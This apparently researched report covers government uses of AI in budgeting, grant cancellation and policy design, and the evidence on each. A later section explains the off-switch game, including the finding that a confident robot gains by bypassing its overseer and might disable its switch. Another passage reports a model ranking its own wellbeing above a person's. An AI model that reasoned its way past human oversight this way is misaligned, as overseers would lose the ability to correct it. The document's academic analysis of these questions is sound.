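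Most of the value judgement was in the words "at all", which set such a low threshold that a passing connection could count as much as a grant's main purpose. The answer contained nothing about the quality of the work. One project given the label was an anthology of fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Government lawyers had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She also found that DOGE, and not the endowment's chairman, had carried out the cancellations. DOGE had put his signature on the letters.

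The cancellations would have been just as unlawful if the staff had read every application, because they discriminated by viewpoint and were made without authority. The chatbot let two people with little knowledge of the humanities sort more than a thousand projects quickly, and it produced what looked like a reason for each cancellation. The correction took 13 months. McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately.

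Her ruling covers only grants. DOGE also used AI on contracts and regulations, where the evidence comes mainly from journalists. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program used only about the first 10,000 characters of each document and flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also misstated contract values, in some cases listing contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. The department said its staff reviewed the suggestions before cancelling anything, and it is unclear how many cancellations resulted from the program.

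In July 2025 the *Washington Post* described a DOGE tool for selecting federal regulations to repeal, with a target of removing about half of some 200,000. The housing department had used it on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it can repeal a regulation, so neither figure is a count of rules repealed.

### Searching for duplicates in South Korea

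South Korea's Ministry of Planning and Budget is preparing a more modest tool, the AI Budget Assistant. When an official types a question, it will search past budget requests, programme descriptions, fiscal statistics and internal reviews. It is meant to find similar programmes and show how their funding has changed, which staff now do by hand.

Reports differ on when the assistant will start. In April 2026 김, a reporter for the newspaper *Herald Business*, gave the date as May 2027. The daily 경향신문 later wrote that five AI services, including the assistant, would start one after another from December 2026. *예산자료 검색·통계 분석 자동화…기획처 'AI 업무혁신' 시동* (김), a report by the news agency Newspim, gives the ministry's more detailed timetable. *예산안 검토·지출 구조조정까지…기획예산처, AI 전면 도입한다* (양) confirms that the assistant is the only one of the five that will not start in 2026.

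| Tool | What it is for | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Macroview | Collects economic, fiscal and market data | December 2026 |
| Spending Magnifier | Uses audits, parliamentary criticism and press reports to suggest programmes for savings | December 2026 |
| Bill Scan | Monitors bills that would cost money | By the end of 2026 |
| Smart Report | Drafts reports | By the end of 2026 |
| AI Budget Assistant | Searches and compares budget requests | January 2027 |

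January 2027 is therefore the best date for the assistant, and the December date belongs to other tools in the same programme. 김 (2026), in *정부, 내년 예산 44.2조 지출효율화…AI로 중복·낭비 찾는다*, reports that the government's proposed 2027 budget includes 44.2 trillion won in savings from 88 measures, and that the government will use AI in future to look for duplication and waste. Those savings are already in the proposal, so they are not evidence that the new tools work.

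Korea's science ministry has gone further. Every year, 166 specialists have up to 30 days to review more than 1,000 government research programmes. According to 구, in *유사·중복 사업 신청 원천 차단”…국가 R&D 예산심의, 독파모 ‘AI’ 도입*, the ministry began piloting an AI system in 2026 that searches for similar programmes and drafts the specialists' opinions. The system was trained on five years of budget documents, including earlier reviewers' opinions.

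Drafting an opinion is closer to recommending than to finding information. A specialist can change the draft, but the draft may affect what she notices and may repeat earlier reviewers' mistakes.

Even a search for duplicates requires judgement. A set of 1,000 programmes contains 499,500 pairs. Suppose 100 of these are real duplicates, and the system finds them all but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would receive about 5,100 pairs, of which only about 2 per cent would be duplicates. They could reduce the false matches by raising the similarity threshold, but would then miss some real duplicates. Two programmes can also have nearly identical descriptions but serve different people, such as clinics in two valleys with no road between them. Whether the second clinic is wasteful depends on how much it matters that patients in both valleys can reach one.

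### Advice on allocation in Russia

Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said in April 2026 that officials were starting to use AI as a "prompter" on how to draw up the budget and divide spending between its items. He said a human specialist still makes the final decision. Ведомости's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* reports that the ministry also plans to use AI models to forecast federal revenue, according to its policy document for 2027 to 2029.

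Lenta.ru reports that AI had already helped the ministry with a more routine task, assigning accounting codes to planned activities. *От тестов к практике* (Голубничая, 2026) quotes Olga Borisova, an academic at the government's Financial University, on three current pilot projects. One checks departments' spending requests and leaves unusual cases to a specialist. Another tests revenue models, and the third is meant to find duplication in requests for extra money.

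These accounts are evidence that pilots exist, but they come from a minister and from a university that works with the ministry, and they include no error rates. Revenue forecasts would be fairly easy to check, because the revenue arrives within a year or so. The ministry could publish the model's forecasts beside those of its own economists, as the Congressional Budget Office does with its past projections. Advice on dividing the money can't be checked this way, because no later figure will show whether the division was right.

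Siluanov's assurance that a specialist has the final word is also hard to assess without knowing what the specialist does. A human official formally signed the letters that cancelled the American humanities grants.

### An AI minister and an AI adviser

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his government. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. This procurement role was an announcement, but Diella was already in documented use as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the state's website.

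Besides choosing the best bid, someone has to write the tender's specification, decide how to weight price and quality, and check whether the contractor delivers. An official who wants to favour a friend's company can specify a product that only it makes, and even an incorruptible scoring system would then choose that company. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors were investigating alleged tender-rigging by the leadership of the state agency that had developed Diella. The allegations do not concern Diella's decisions, but they show why it matters who sets up and supplies such a system.

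The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Its stated job is to analyse decisions and give technical advice. Ministers everywhere already receive computer-generated forecasts, so the system's cabinet membership may change little. To tell, outsiders would need to see what the system advised and how often ministers changed their minds as a result.

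### What have successful systems achieved?

Some of the best evidence of success comes from a system that makes the whole decision. Before 2003, applicants to New York City's public high schools could list five programmes, and about 30,000 students a year ended up at a school they had not listed. The city then adopted a matching algorithm that economists had helped to design. Students could rank up to 12 programmes, and the algorithm works as follows:

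1. Each student applies to her first choice.
2. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to her next choice, and programmes compare the new applicants with those they are holding.
4. The process stops when no rejected student has a choice left to try.

*The New York City High School Match* (2005), by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth, reports that in the matching algorithm's first year only about 3,000 students went to a school they had not listed. Some of the improvement probably came from the longer lists. The algorithm cannot create more places at good schools, and people still decide which applicants have priority. But it uses preferences that families state themselves, whereas Robodebt inferred people's earnings from an average. Mistakes also show up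 within months, when students receive their offers.

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a system that only makes recommendations. In their randomised trial, American social workers deciding which reports of child mistreatment to investigate saw an algorithm's risk score for some reports but not others. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access to the score reduced hospital treatment for child injuries by about a fifth. The workers did not simply follow the score, so the benefit seems to have come from combining it with their own knowledge. Because the trial was randomised, this is strong evidence for the places it covered, though hospital records omit untreated injuries.

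The evidence for tools that find and summarise information is weaker. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product separately and did not find robust evidence that it made staff more productive. People may overestimate the time they save, or spend it checking the output.

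Figures for the newer tools mostly measure activity. Korea's tax service has counted 180,000 users and 350,000 questions for its chatbot, but these counts don't show how many answers were right. Borisova forecasts that AI could cut the time Russian officials take to route a document from seven minutes to two.

The Korean research review would suit a randomised trial. It covers more than 1,000 programmes a year, so the science ministry could have specialists review a random half with the AI system and the other half without it. A separate panel, not told which programmes were reviewed with the system, could then check the duplicates the specialists found. This would show whether the tool finds real duplication and how often it leads specialists to cut something useful. It could not show whether the research was worth funding, since some of the results may take decades to appear.

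## Can an AI system design a policy, and whose values would it apply?

Most AI systems used by governments search, forecast or recommend within a policy that people have already designed. In simulations and short games, researchers have also trained AI systems to design the policy itself, usually a tax or a rule for sharing money. Each time, somebody had to choose what the system should maximise.

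### Taxes in a simulated economy

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that raise its score. Four or ten simulated workers collected wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. Each learned to earn as much as possible with as little effort as possible. A simulated planner learned to set tax rates for seven income bands at the start of each of ten "years", and the revenue was shared equally among the workers. To keep the workers and planner from disrupting each other's learning, the researchers first trained the workers without taxes, then under random taxes, and only then let the planner optimise tax rates.

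The planner pursued one of two objectives:

score 1 = equality × total output

score 2 = average wellbeing, with each worker weighted by 1 ÷ income

Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount of money and 0 if one worker has it all. Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an economy without taxes, a simplified version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax.

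| Objective | Gain over the Saez formula, 4 workers | Gain, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × output | over 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted wellbeing | over 8% | 2% |

In a simpler economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same taxes as the formula gives, which is good evidence that the learning method works. In the fuller simulation, high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, and the planner still scored best.

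The ranking of the other taxes depended on the objective. The Saez formula always did better than the American schedule on weighted wellbeing, but often did worse on equality × output. Multiplying equality by output is also a choice, and no simulation can show whether it is the right one. Suppose one tax produces equality of 0.4 and output of 1,000, and another produces 0.6 and 700. The second wins by 420 to 400. If the designers had multiplied output by the square root of equality instead, the first would win by 632 to 542.

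The other objective weights each worker's welfare by 1 ÷ income and also assumes that extra money is worth less to people who have more. Together, these make an extra coin count roughly 43 per cent as much for a worker who has twice as much money, close to the 41 per cent implied by the British Treasury's elasticity of 1.3.

Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), presents a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies either. Later projects use language models, AI systems that write text. In *TaxAgent* (2025) a language model sets the taxes. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates workers with written biographies that match American census data, and a planner that revises the tax after each simulated year.

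### A sharing rule that players voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid choosing an objective for other people by training a system to design a rule that players would vote for.

In their game, four people receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among them. Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows what three standard rules would pay in this example, and how the AI system's rule did against each in the real votes.

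| Rival rule | Divides the fund | Richest player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66% (513 of 776) |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 61% (450 of 740) |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 55% (951 of 1,744) |

The researchers recorded people playing, trained simulated players to imitate them, and had the system search for the rule that won most of the simulated votes. New groups then played for real money under two rules and voted on which to use again. The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It won 63 per cent of votes against human referees who had practised the task. It had no clear lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when inequality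 was greatest, winning 47 per cent of the vote.

A second version, trained on perfectly rational simulated players, did worse. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mainly the three poorer players, the richest stopped contributing, and the group ended up with less to share. Overall, 57 per cent of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour.

Koster and colleagues say their method relieves researchers of the burden of choosing an objective, but winning votes is itself an objective. Suppose one rule pays four players 10, 10, 10 and 0, and another pays each of them 9. The first wins by three votes to one, but a designer who wanted the largest total, or the best result for the worst-off player, would choose the second. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, but someone would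 have to decide how much. People who are not playing have no vote, which matters more for a flood barrier than for a half-hour game.

In 2025 Koster and others published a related experiment in *Nature Communications*, in which players could exhaust a shared resource. This time they trained the system to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes. After studying what it had learned, they wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players liked it better. Neither experiment was a proposal for government by AI, which they explicitly declined to support in the 2022 paper.

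### Asking a language model for a budget

A language model can divide a budget even if no one gives it an objective function. Its answer still ranks the budget's purposes, and that ranking comes from the model's training and the wording of the request.

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 items in twelve areas. They made each request six times. The table compares the models' average with approximate European spending and, as a check, with what each area would get if a model gave all 72 items the same amount.

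| Area | Average of the four models | Approximate actual share | Equal split of 72 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% | 6.9% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 15.3% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 8–9% | 2% | 9.7% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 8.3% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, which focuses heavily on housing and youth unemployment, more than they reflect real accounts. The last column suggests that part of the pattern may instead come from how the researchers divided up the list, with five items for pensions and seven for housing. In all five areas, the models' average is closer to an equal split than to actual spending. The request also mentioned housing shortages in both countries. The researchers did not vary the wording, so their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

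Another flaw in the comparison with real spending is that the actual shares cover little beyond pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, while the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same total. Real pension spending also follows from promises already in law, so a model that divides the money afresh may set defensible priorities and still produce a budget that no government could carry out.

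The allocations also varied between models and between runs of the same model. For Spain, GPT-4o allocated 7.9 per cent to pensions and Claude allocated 25.6 per cent. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 per cent across six identical requests. The significance tests add little to these figures, because several of the reported statistics are larger than 24 runs per country could produce.

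In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 language models trade efficiency against equality. Each model assigned maths and reading questions to twelve smaller models of varying ability. Giving most questions to the most able models produced more correct answers per unit of cost, but left the others with little to do. The researchers scored the results by multiplying equality by efficiency, as in the AI Economist.

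Most models favoured efficiency. The best model scored 30.1, while a simple rule of always choosing the recipient who had received the fewest questions scored 36.5. Random assignment scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the 20 models. Instructions also affected the results. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average. The study measures how models share out work among programs, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat people who need care or money.

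A biased allocation could also influence the officials who read it. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite a 2024 experiment by Fisher and others, in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their allocations moved towards the model's bias, whatever their own politics.

### Simulated citizens and real voters

Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on local projects, offers a better comparison because cities record what people chose. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) has two language models predict how many votes each project received in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. The Wrocław votes took place in 2017 and 2018, before developers trained these models, so a correct prediction there might repeat results from the training data.

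*LLM Voting* (Joshua Yang and others, 2024) compared language models with people in a voting experiment. The order of the projects and the voting method both affected the models' choices. Giving the models personal descriptions brought their votes closer to the human ones, but the researchers warned that simulated voters could make collective choices less diverse. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report a more favourable result from Gudiño and others (2024), whose models predicted individuals' votes on new proposals better than a rule based on party did. But Lee and others (2025) found that simulated South Koreans overemphasised ideology on divisive issues.

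A good forecast of votes could help a council spot a proposal that residents will hate. It cannot replace the vote, because residents may change their minds after hearing the arguments, and they have a right to be asked even when the answer is predictable.

Models can also choose projects based on residents' stated preferences. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), they scored slightly higher on average when they received the preferences in words (0.695) rather than as tables of numbers (0.673). One model stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget, while a simple step-by-step rule would have spent $481,400.

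In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) had language models write the rule for turning votes into funded projects, while residents still cast the votes. On more than 600 real cases from four countries, these rules generally scored higher than existing ones on voter satisfaction and about the same on fairness. The researchers chose the formulas for both measures, but a city can read a rule and test it on last year's votes before using it.

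### How many lives for one?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tries to measure a language model's values directly. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then gave each outcome the score that best predicted the choices. The largest models seldom contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers also fitted a curve to choices about different numbers of lives:

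utility of saving N lives in a country = a × ln(N) + b

On this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Such preferences appear only across many comparisons, and a model may deny them if asked directly. Anyone can look up and dispute the value the US transport department places on a life, but an official using a chatbot would have no reason to suspect that it values some lives more than others.

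The curve makes the exact figure fragile. If a is the same for two countries,

exchange rate = e^(difference in b ÷ a)

When a is 1, a difference of 2.3 means that ten lives in one country count as much as one in the other. A difference of 1.4 lowers that number from ten to about four. A modest error in the measured preferences can therefore greatly change how many lives in one country count as much as one in the other.

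The same study measured patience by offering models $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the yearly discount shrinks as the delay grows. *Utility Engineering* treats this as a sign that models give considerable weight to the future, but five years of delay is weak evidence for that, because curves that are close at five years can differ greatly later. For example, the hyperbolic curve 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × years) values $1 in five years at 67 cents, and a constant 10 per cent discount rate values it at 62 cents. At a hundred years, the values are 9 cents and less than a hundredth of a cent. An earlier study by Goli and Singh (2024), cited in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), found by contrast that models were less patient than people.

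### Are the measured values stable?

*Utility Engineering* reports that its results held when the questions were translated, rephrased or preceded by unrelated text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead. They told five models to make each choice on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

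The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same across tasks, but the exchange rates between them changed by a median factor of 2.47. Suppose a ministry's model values one rural life as much as 1.5 urban lives when it drafts a report. A change of that size could lower the figure to 0.6 when it drafts a press release, reversing the priority. More capable models were not more consistent. In a related test on ranking countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most with the task and the small Llama-3.1-8B changed least.

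A model can be consistent within each task and apply different values in the next, so this finding can be right even though other results seem to contradict it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a separate ranking to the choices of each of seven models in each of four subjects, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices that the researchers had held back. Those choices came in the same format as the ones used to fit the rankings, so they tested consistency only within a task.

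Even when a model's choices are consistent, they may not govern its behaviour. The same paper reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour, whereas *Utility Engineering* found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions. That is far better than chance, but the ranking still doesn't explain many of the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable scale in dollars can reproduce the judgements that models make on a person's behalf, and its conclusion is more negative.

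A model's training history can also affect how much its answers change under pressure, which a test of the finished model's opinions would not show. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had reached the same political preference by different routes. Versions that already had a preference after the first stage of training generally changed their answers less under pressure than those that had started neutral.

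The dispute matters less to a public body than it might seem, because even a stable exchange rate of ten lives to one would be unacceptable, and an unstable one would let whoever words the request help set the value of a life. *Utility Engineering* proposes retraining models to match the values of a citizens' assembly, and reports that this reduced political bias. However, a language model simulated the assembly, so no citizen had approved the result.

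### Tools for exploring futures

Two recent tools help people plan under deep uncertainty and leave the choice of plan to them. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12,278 people at an outdoor university graduation. A language model generates each person's intended destination and a reason for it, and ordinary software moves the crowd. Planners can start a fire, close an exit or reword an announcement, then watch the result and ask simulated individuals why they ran the wrong way.

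Five emergency planners used the tool to compare alternatives in three evacuation scenarios, and it helped them find weaknesses in their plans that they had not noticed. The experiment shows that the tool can prompt useful questions, which is valuable when nobody has a complete list of what might go wrong. It doesn't show that a real crowd would behave like the simulated one, and Li and colleagues have not validated the tool beyond this setting. Planners can also rehearse parts of an evacuation because it ends within hours, but they can't rehearse fifty years of sea-level rise.

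Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) worked on an earlier stage, in which people turn their worries into the kind of computer model that Robust Decision Making needs. In their procedure, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant reads a plain description of a problem, identifies the goals, possible actions and uncertainties, suggests other points of view, combines them and writes the code for the model. People check and correct each step.

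They tested it on two hypothetical problems: a town polluting a lake and a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. In both cases, the procedure produced acceptable programs after a few rounds of correction. The lake problem is a standard exercise whose published solution may have been in the model's training data, so the researchers added the electricity problem as a harder test. They wrote the descriptions of both problems themselves. Whether the procedure would help farmers and engineers who disagree about a real valley remains untested.

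A language model could improve the list of effects and futures to test by suggesting a forgotten group or an unusual drought. Its suggestions could also make the list look complete, so that nobody asks what is missing.

### From a simulation to a real economy

The AI Economist shows that a computer can find better taxes than a standard formula does when it can test them millions of times in a simulated economy. How far this applies to a real country depends on how closely the simulation resembles it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the system's ranking of taxes assumes people respond only in ways the simulation allows.

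Zheng and colleagues argue that their approach avoids a classic weakness of economic forecasts, which can fail because people change their behaviour when policy changes. The simulated workers do adapt, but only by moving, gathering, trading, building and timing their income. They cannot emigrate, hire an accountant, have children or vote the planner out. Their skills are also fixed, so the simulation assumes that a tax has no effect on how many people train as doctors. Over decades, a tax could have such an effect, and it may matter more than how many hours today's doctors work.

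More computing power does not remove the problem. An optimiser that compares a vast number of tax schedules will tend to pick ones that score well because of errors in the simulation, much as the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Using language models as the simulated workers makes the behaviour richer, but it also adds the models' errors about people.

Koster and colleagues have stronger evidence on one point, because real people chose the rule and earned money under it. Their failed "rational" version also shows what can happen when a designer misjudges human behaviour. But the players were strangers who earned up to £8 and met online for 20 to 30 minutes, so they could not teach their children to avoid the rule or campaign for a different one.

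Researchers could test these systems on past tax reforms. They could give a simulation only the data available before a reform, have it predict how earnings, revenue and inequality would change, and compare the prediction with what happened over the next twenty years. Language models would need special care, since their training data may include the outcome. A simulation that predicted the effects of many reforms in different countries accurately would deserve some trust on similar ones. Its predictions would still be weak evidence about taxes unlike any a country has tried, which are the policies an AI designer is most likely to add to those economists can already propose.

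## Which parts of a long-term decision can be delegated, and on what terms?

A public body seldom has to choose between making a whole decision itself and handing all of it to a machine. A long-term decision consists of several tasks, and a system that suits one of them may be a poor choice for the next. Four questions help to separate them:

- Would errors show in time for someone to correct them?
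- Can people reverse the step?
- Do the people affected agree on the objective?
- Does an identifiable person or body answer for the result?

### When to build a reservoir

Suppose a water company expects demand to outgrow supply in 2045. A new reservoir would take 15 years to plan and build and would flood a farming valley, so the company has to start by 2030 if it wants one. (The example is invented.)

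| Task | Do errors show in time? | Reversible? | Agreed objective? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List options and futures | Omissions may never show | Yes, until work starts | Mostly | Company planners |
| Model the effects | Within weeks for river flow, too late for 2045 demand | Yes | Yes, accuracy | Company modellers |
| Search for failures | People can check what it finds, not what it misses | Yes | Yes | Company engineers |
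| Set weights | No measurement can show a weight to be wrong | Yes, until work starts | No | Elected ministers |
| Choose | Only after decades | Not once the valley is under water | No | Elected ministers |
| Monitor | Yes, with a second set of gauges | Yes | Mostly | Company and regulator |
| Revise the plan | Depends on the change | A survey yes, a dam no | Partly | Company, then ministers |

Searching for ways a plan could fail is the easiest task to delegate, because people can check each result. If the system reports that the plan fails when a two-year drought follows a burst main, an engineer can run that case again. A search that finds no failures proves much less, because it may have missed some. A system can also safely add options to the list, since people can review them, but a person should approve any deletion, because later reviewers won't see the deleted option.

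Delegating forecasts for 2045 is riskier than it looks, because an error may be discovered too late to undo its effects. Suppose the system wrongly predicts that the shortage will begin in 2050, so the company starts work on the reservoir in 2035. By 2038 demand is clearly above the forecast. The company can replace the forecast in an afternoon, but the reservoir still can't be ready before 2050, so customers face five years of restrictions.

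Setting weights fails the test of agreement, because it means deciding how many farms are worth flooding to avoid a year of restrictions, and the farmers and the city will give different answers. A system can still help by showing how the best start date changes with the weights. If every plausible set of weights favours starting by 2030, ministers don't need to settle which weights are right.

The final choice fails three of the tests, but an adaptive plan can divide it into smaller choices. The company could let a system order a ground survey whenever measured demand crosses a level that ministers have set, because a needless survey wastes only a little money. Ministers would still decide whether to approve the dam.

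### A system that is unsure of its objective

People may want to stop a system before it acts, even on a step they have delegated to it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to let them. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what she values. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

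Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and she knows which.

act without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

wait for a reliable overseer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for the person to decide is best because her answer contains information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking, and if there is any chance that she will overrule it wrongly, it does better by deciding without her.

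Real overseers make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and errors:

value of waiting = P(good) × P(she approves if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she approves if bad) × average loss

If she errs at the same rate e in both cases, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e, or 6 − 14e. It therefore beats doing nothing until she errs about 43 per cent of the time, which is not far from tossing a coin. The margin shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

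| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Wait for a perfect overseer | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot is sometimes right to bypass its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a confident robot has the same reason to bypass its overseer even when it is wrong.

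Their formula for a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve shows what makes oversight worth having:

incentive to wait = variance of the robot's belief × responsiveness − size of the expected value × chance that she overrules the robot

Responsiveness is how much more likely she is to approve an action as its value to her rises. If her answers are unrelated to that value, responsiveness is zero and waiting is never better than the best alternative.

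A system's level of doubt has to match the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Getting the level of doubt right is hard for outcomes that nobody will observe for decades.

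The model also leaves out much of what makes public decisions difficult. It assumes a single person with one set of values who knows what the action is worth to her. Nobody knows what the reservoir will be worth in 2080, and people in the valley and the city disagree about what matters. The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds an overseer with limited reasoning ability and finds that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, the analysis assumes that both sides start from the same known probabilities and interact only once.

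The off-switch game is therefore a good argument against building systems that treat a stated objective as complete. It doesn't show that deferring to a person makes a decision legitimate, or that the person will judge well.

### The central-bank precedent

Supporters of wider delegation expect machines to be more consistent than officials, to look further ahead and to ignore lobbyists. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms can improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. He adds that a known fault is often easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did hundreds of thousands of times.

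Democracies already delegate one long-term task, setting interest rates, to people whom voters can't remove. Lowering inflation hurts at first and helps later, so politicians facing an election are tempted to put it off. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), the economist Alan Blinder, who had just served as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, noted that this argument applies equally well to taxes. He sketched, without quite endorsing, an independent tax authority that would work out the details after Congress had set the goals.

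Blinder also saw why it is hard to decide which policies to delegate. Interest groups do the most damage where a policy creates identifiable winners and losers, which is a reason to give such policies to independent experts. But these policies also depend most on value judgements, so there is a case for leaving them to elected politicians. A reservoir that drowns one valley to supply a city is one example.

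In his book *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes seven conditions for giving power to an independent agency. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. The table applies the conditions to three tasks, and the judgements in it are not Tucker's.

| Condition | Interest rates | Timing of a reservoir | Dividing a national budget |
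|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers can specify the goal | Mostly | Mostly, as a drought the supply must survive | No |
| Society has stable preferences about a serious harm | Yes | Partly | No |
| Politicians struggle to keep to a settled policy | Yes | Yes, since bills rise long before the benefits | For debt, yes |
| The tools work and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | For the dam, yes; for 2045 demand, no | No |
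| No big choices about who gains or about values | Mostly | No | No |
| The legislature can oversee the results | Yes | Only after decades | Partly |
| Prestige can bind the decision-makers to the goal | Yes | For people, yes | For people, yes |

Dividing a budget most clearly fails the conditions for delegation, because its purpose is to decide who gains. The timing of a reservoir meets them better, and an independent body could reasonably decide it if ministers had already settled what to do about the valley. The last condition is a problem for any machine because software has no reputation to protect, although the company that sells it does. A central banker who lets inflation rise, for example, will lose the respect of her colleagues.

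Tucker also denies that expertise is enough to justify independence, since experts can advise politicians who then decide. Much of the case for AI depends on superior analysis, so on his view that part of the case supports using AI as an adviser. The stronger argument for giving AI power is that this would let a government commit itself to a policy, but a government can do that by publishing a rule, without AI.

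The precedent of independent central banks is open to dispute. Blinder credits them with lower inflation and steadier growth in many countries, but countries that dislike inflation may also be the ones that create such banks. *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile* (Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru, 2023) goes further and calls their independence a chimera. Even if Blinder is right, a central bank can reverse an interest rate change at its next meeting and see within a few years whether inflation fell, whereas a decision to build a reservoir can't be reversed or judged that quickly.

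Governments may also delegate the wrong tasks. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) compares the division of tasks that would serve society best with the one that politicians seeking re-election would choose. In its model, politicians keep the power to redistribute money, because it wins votes, and delegate risky tasks so that someone else takes the blame. Delegating to an AI system would also be a convenient way to shift blame. US government lawyers have already tried to blame a chatbot for how officials classified humanities grants.

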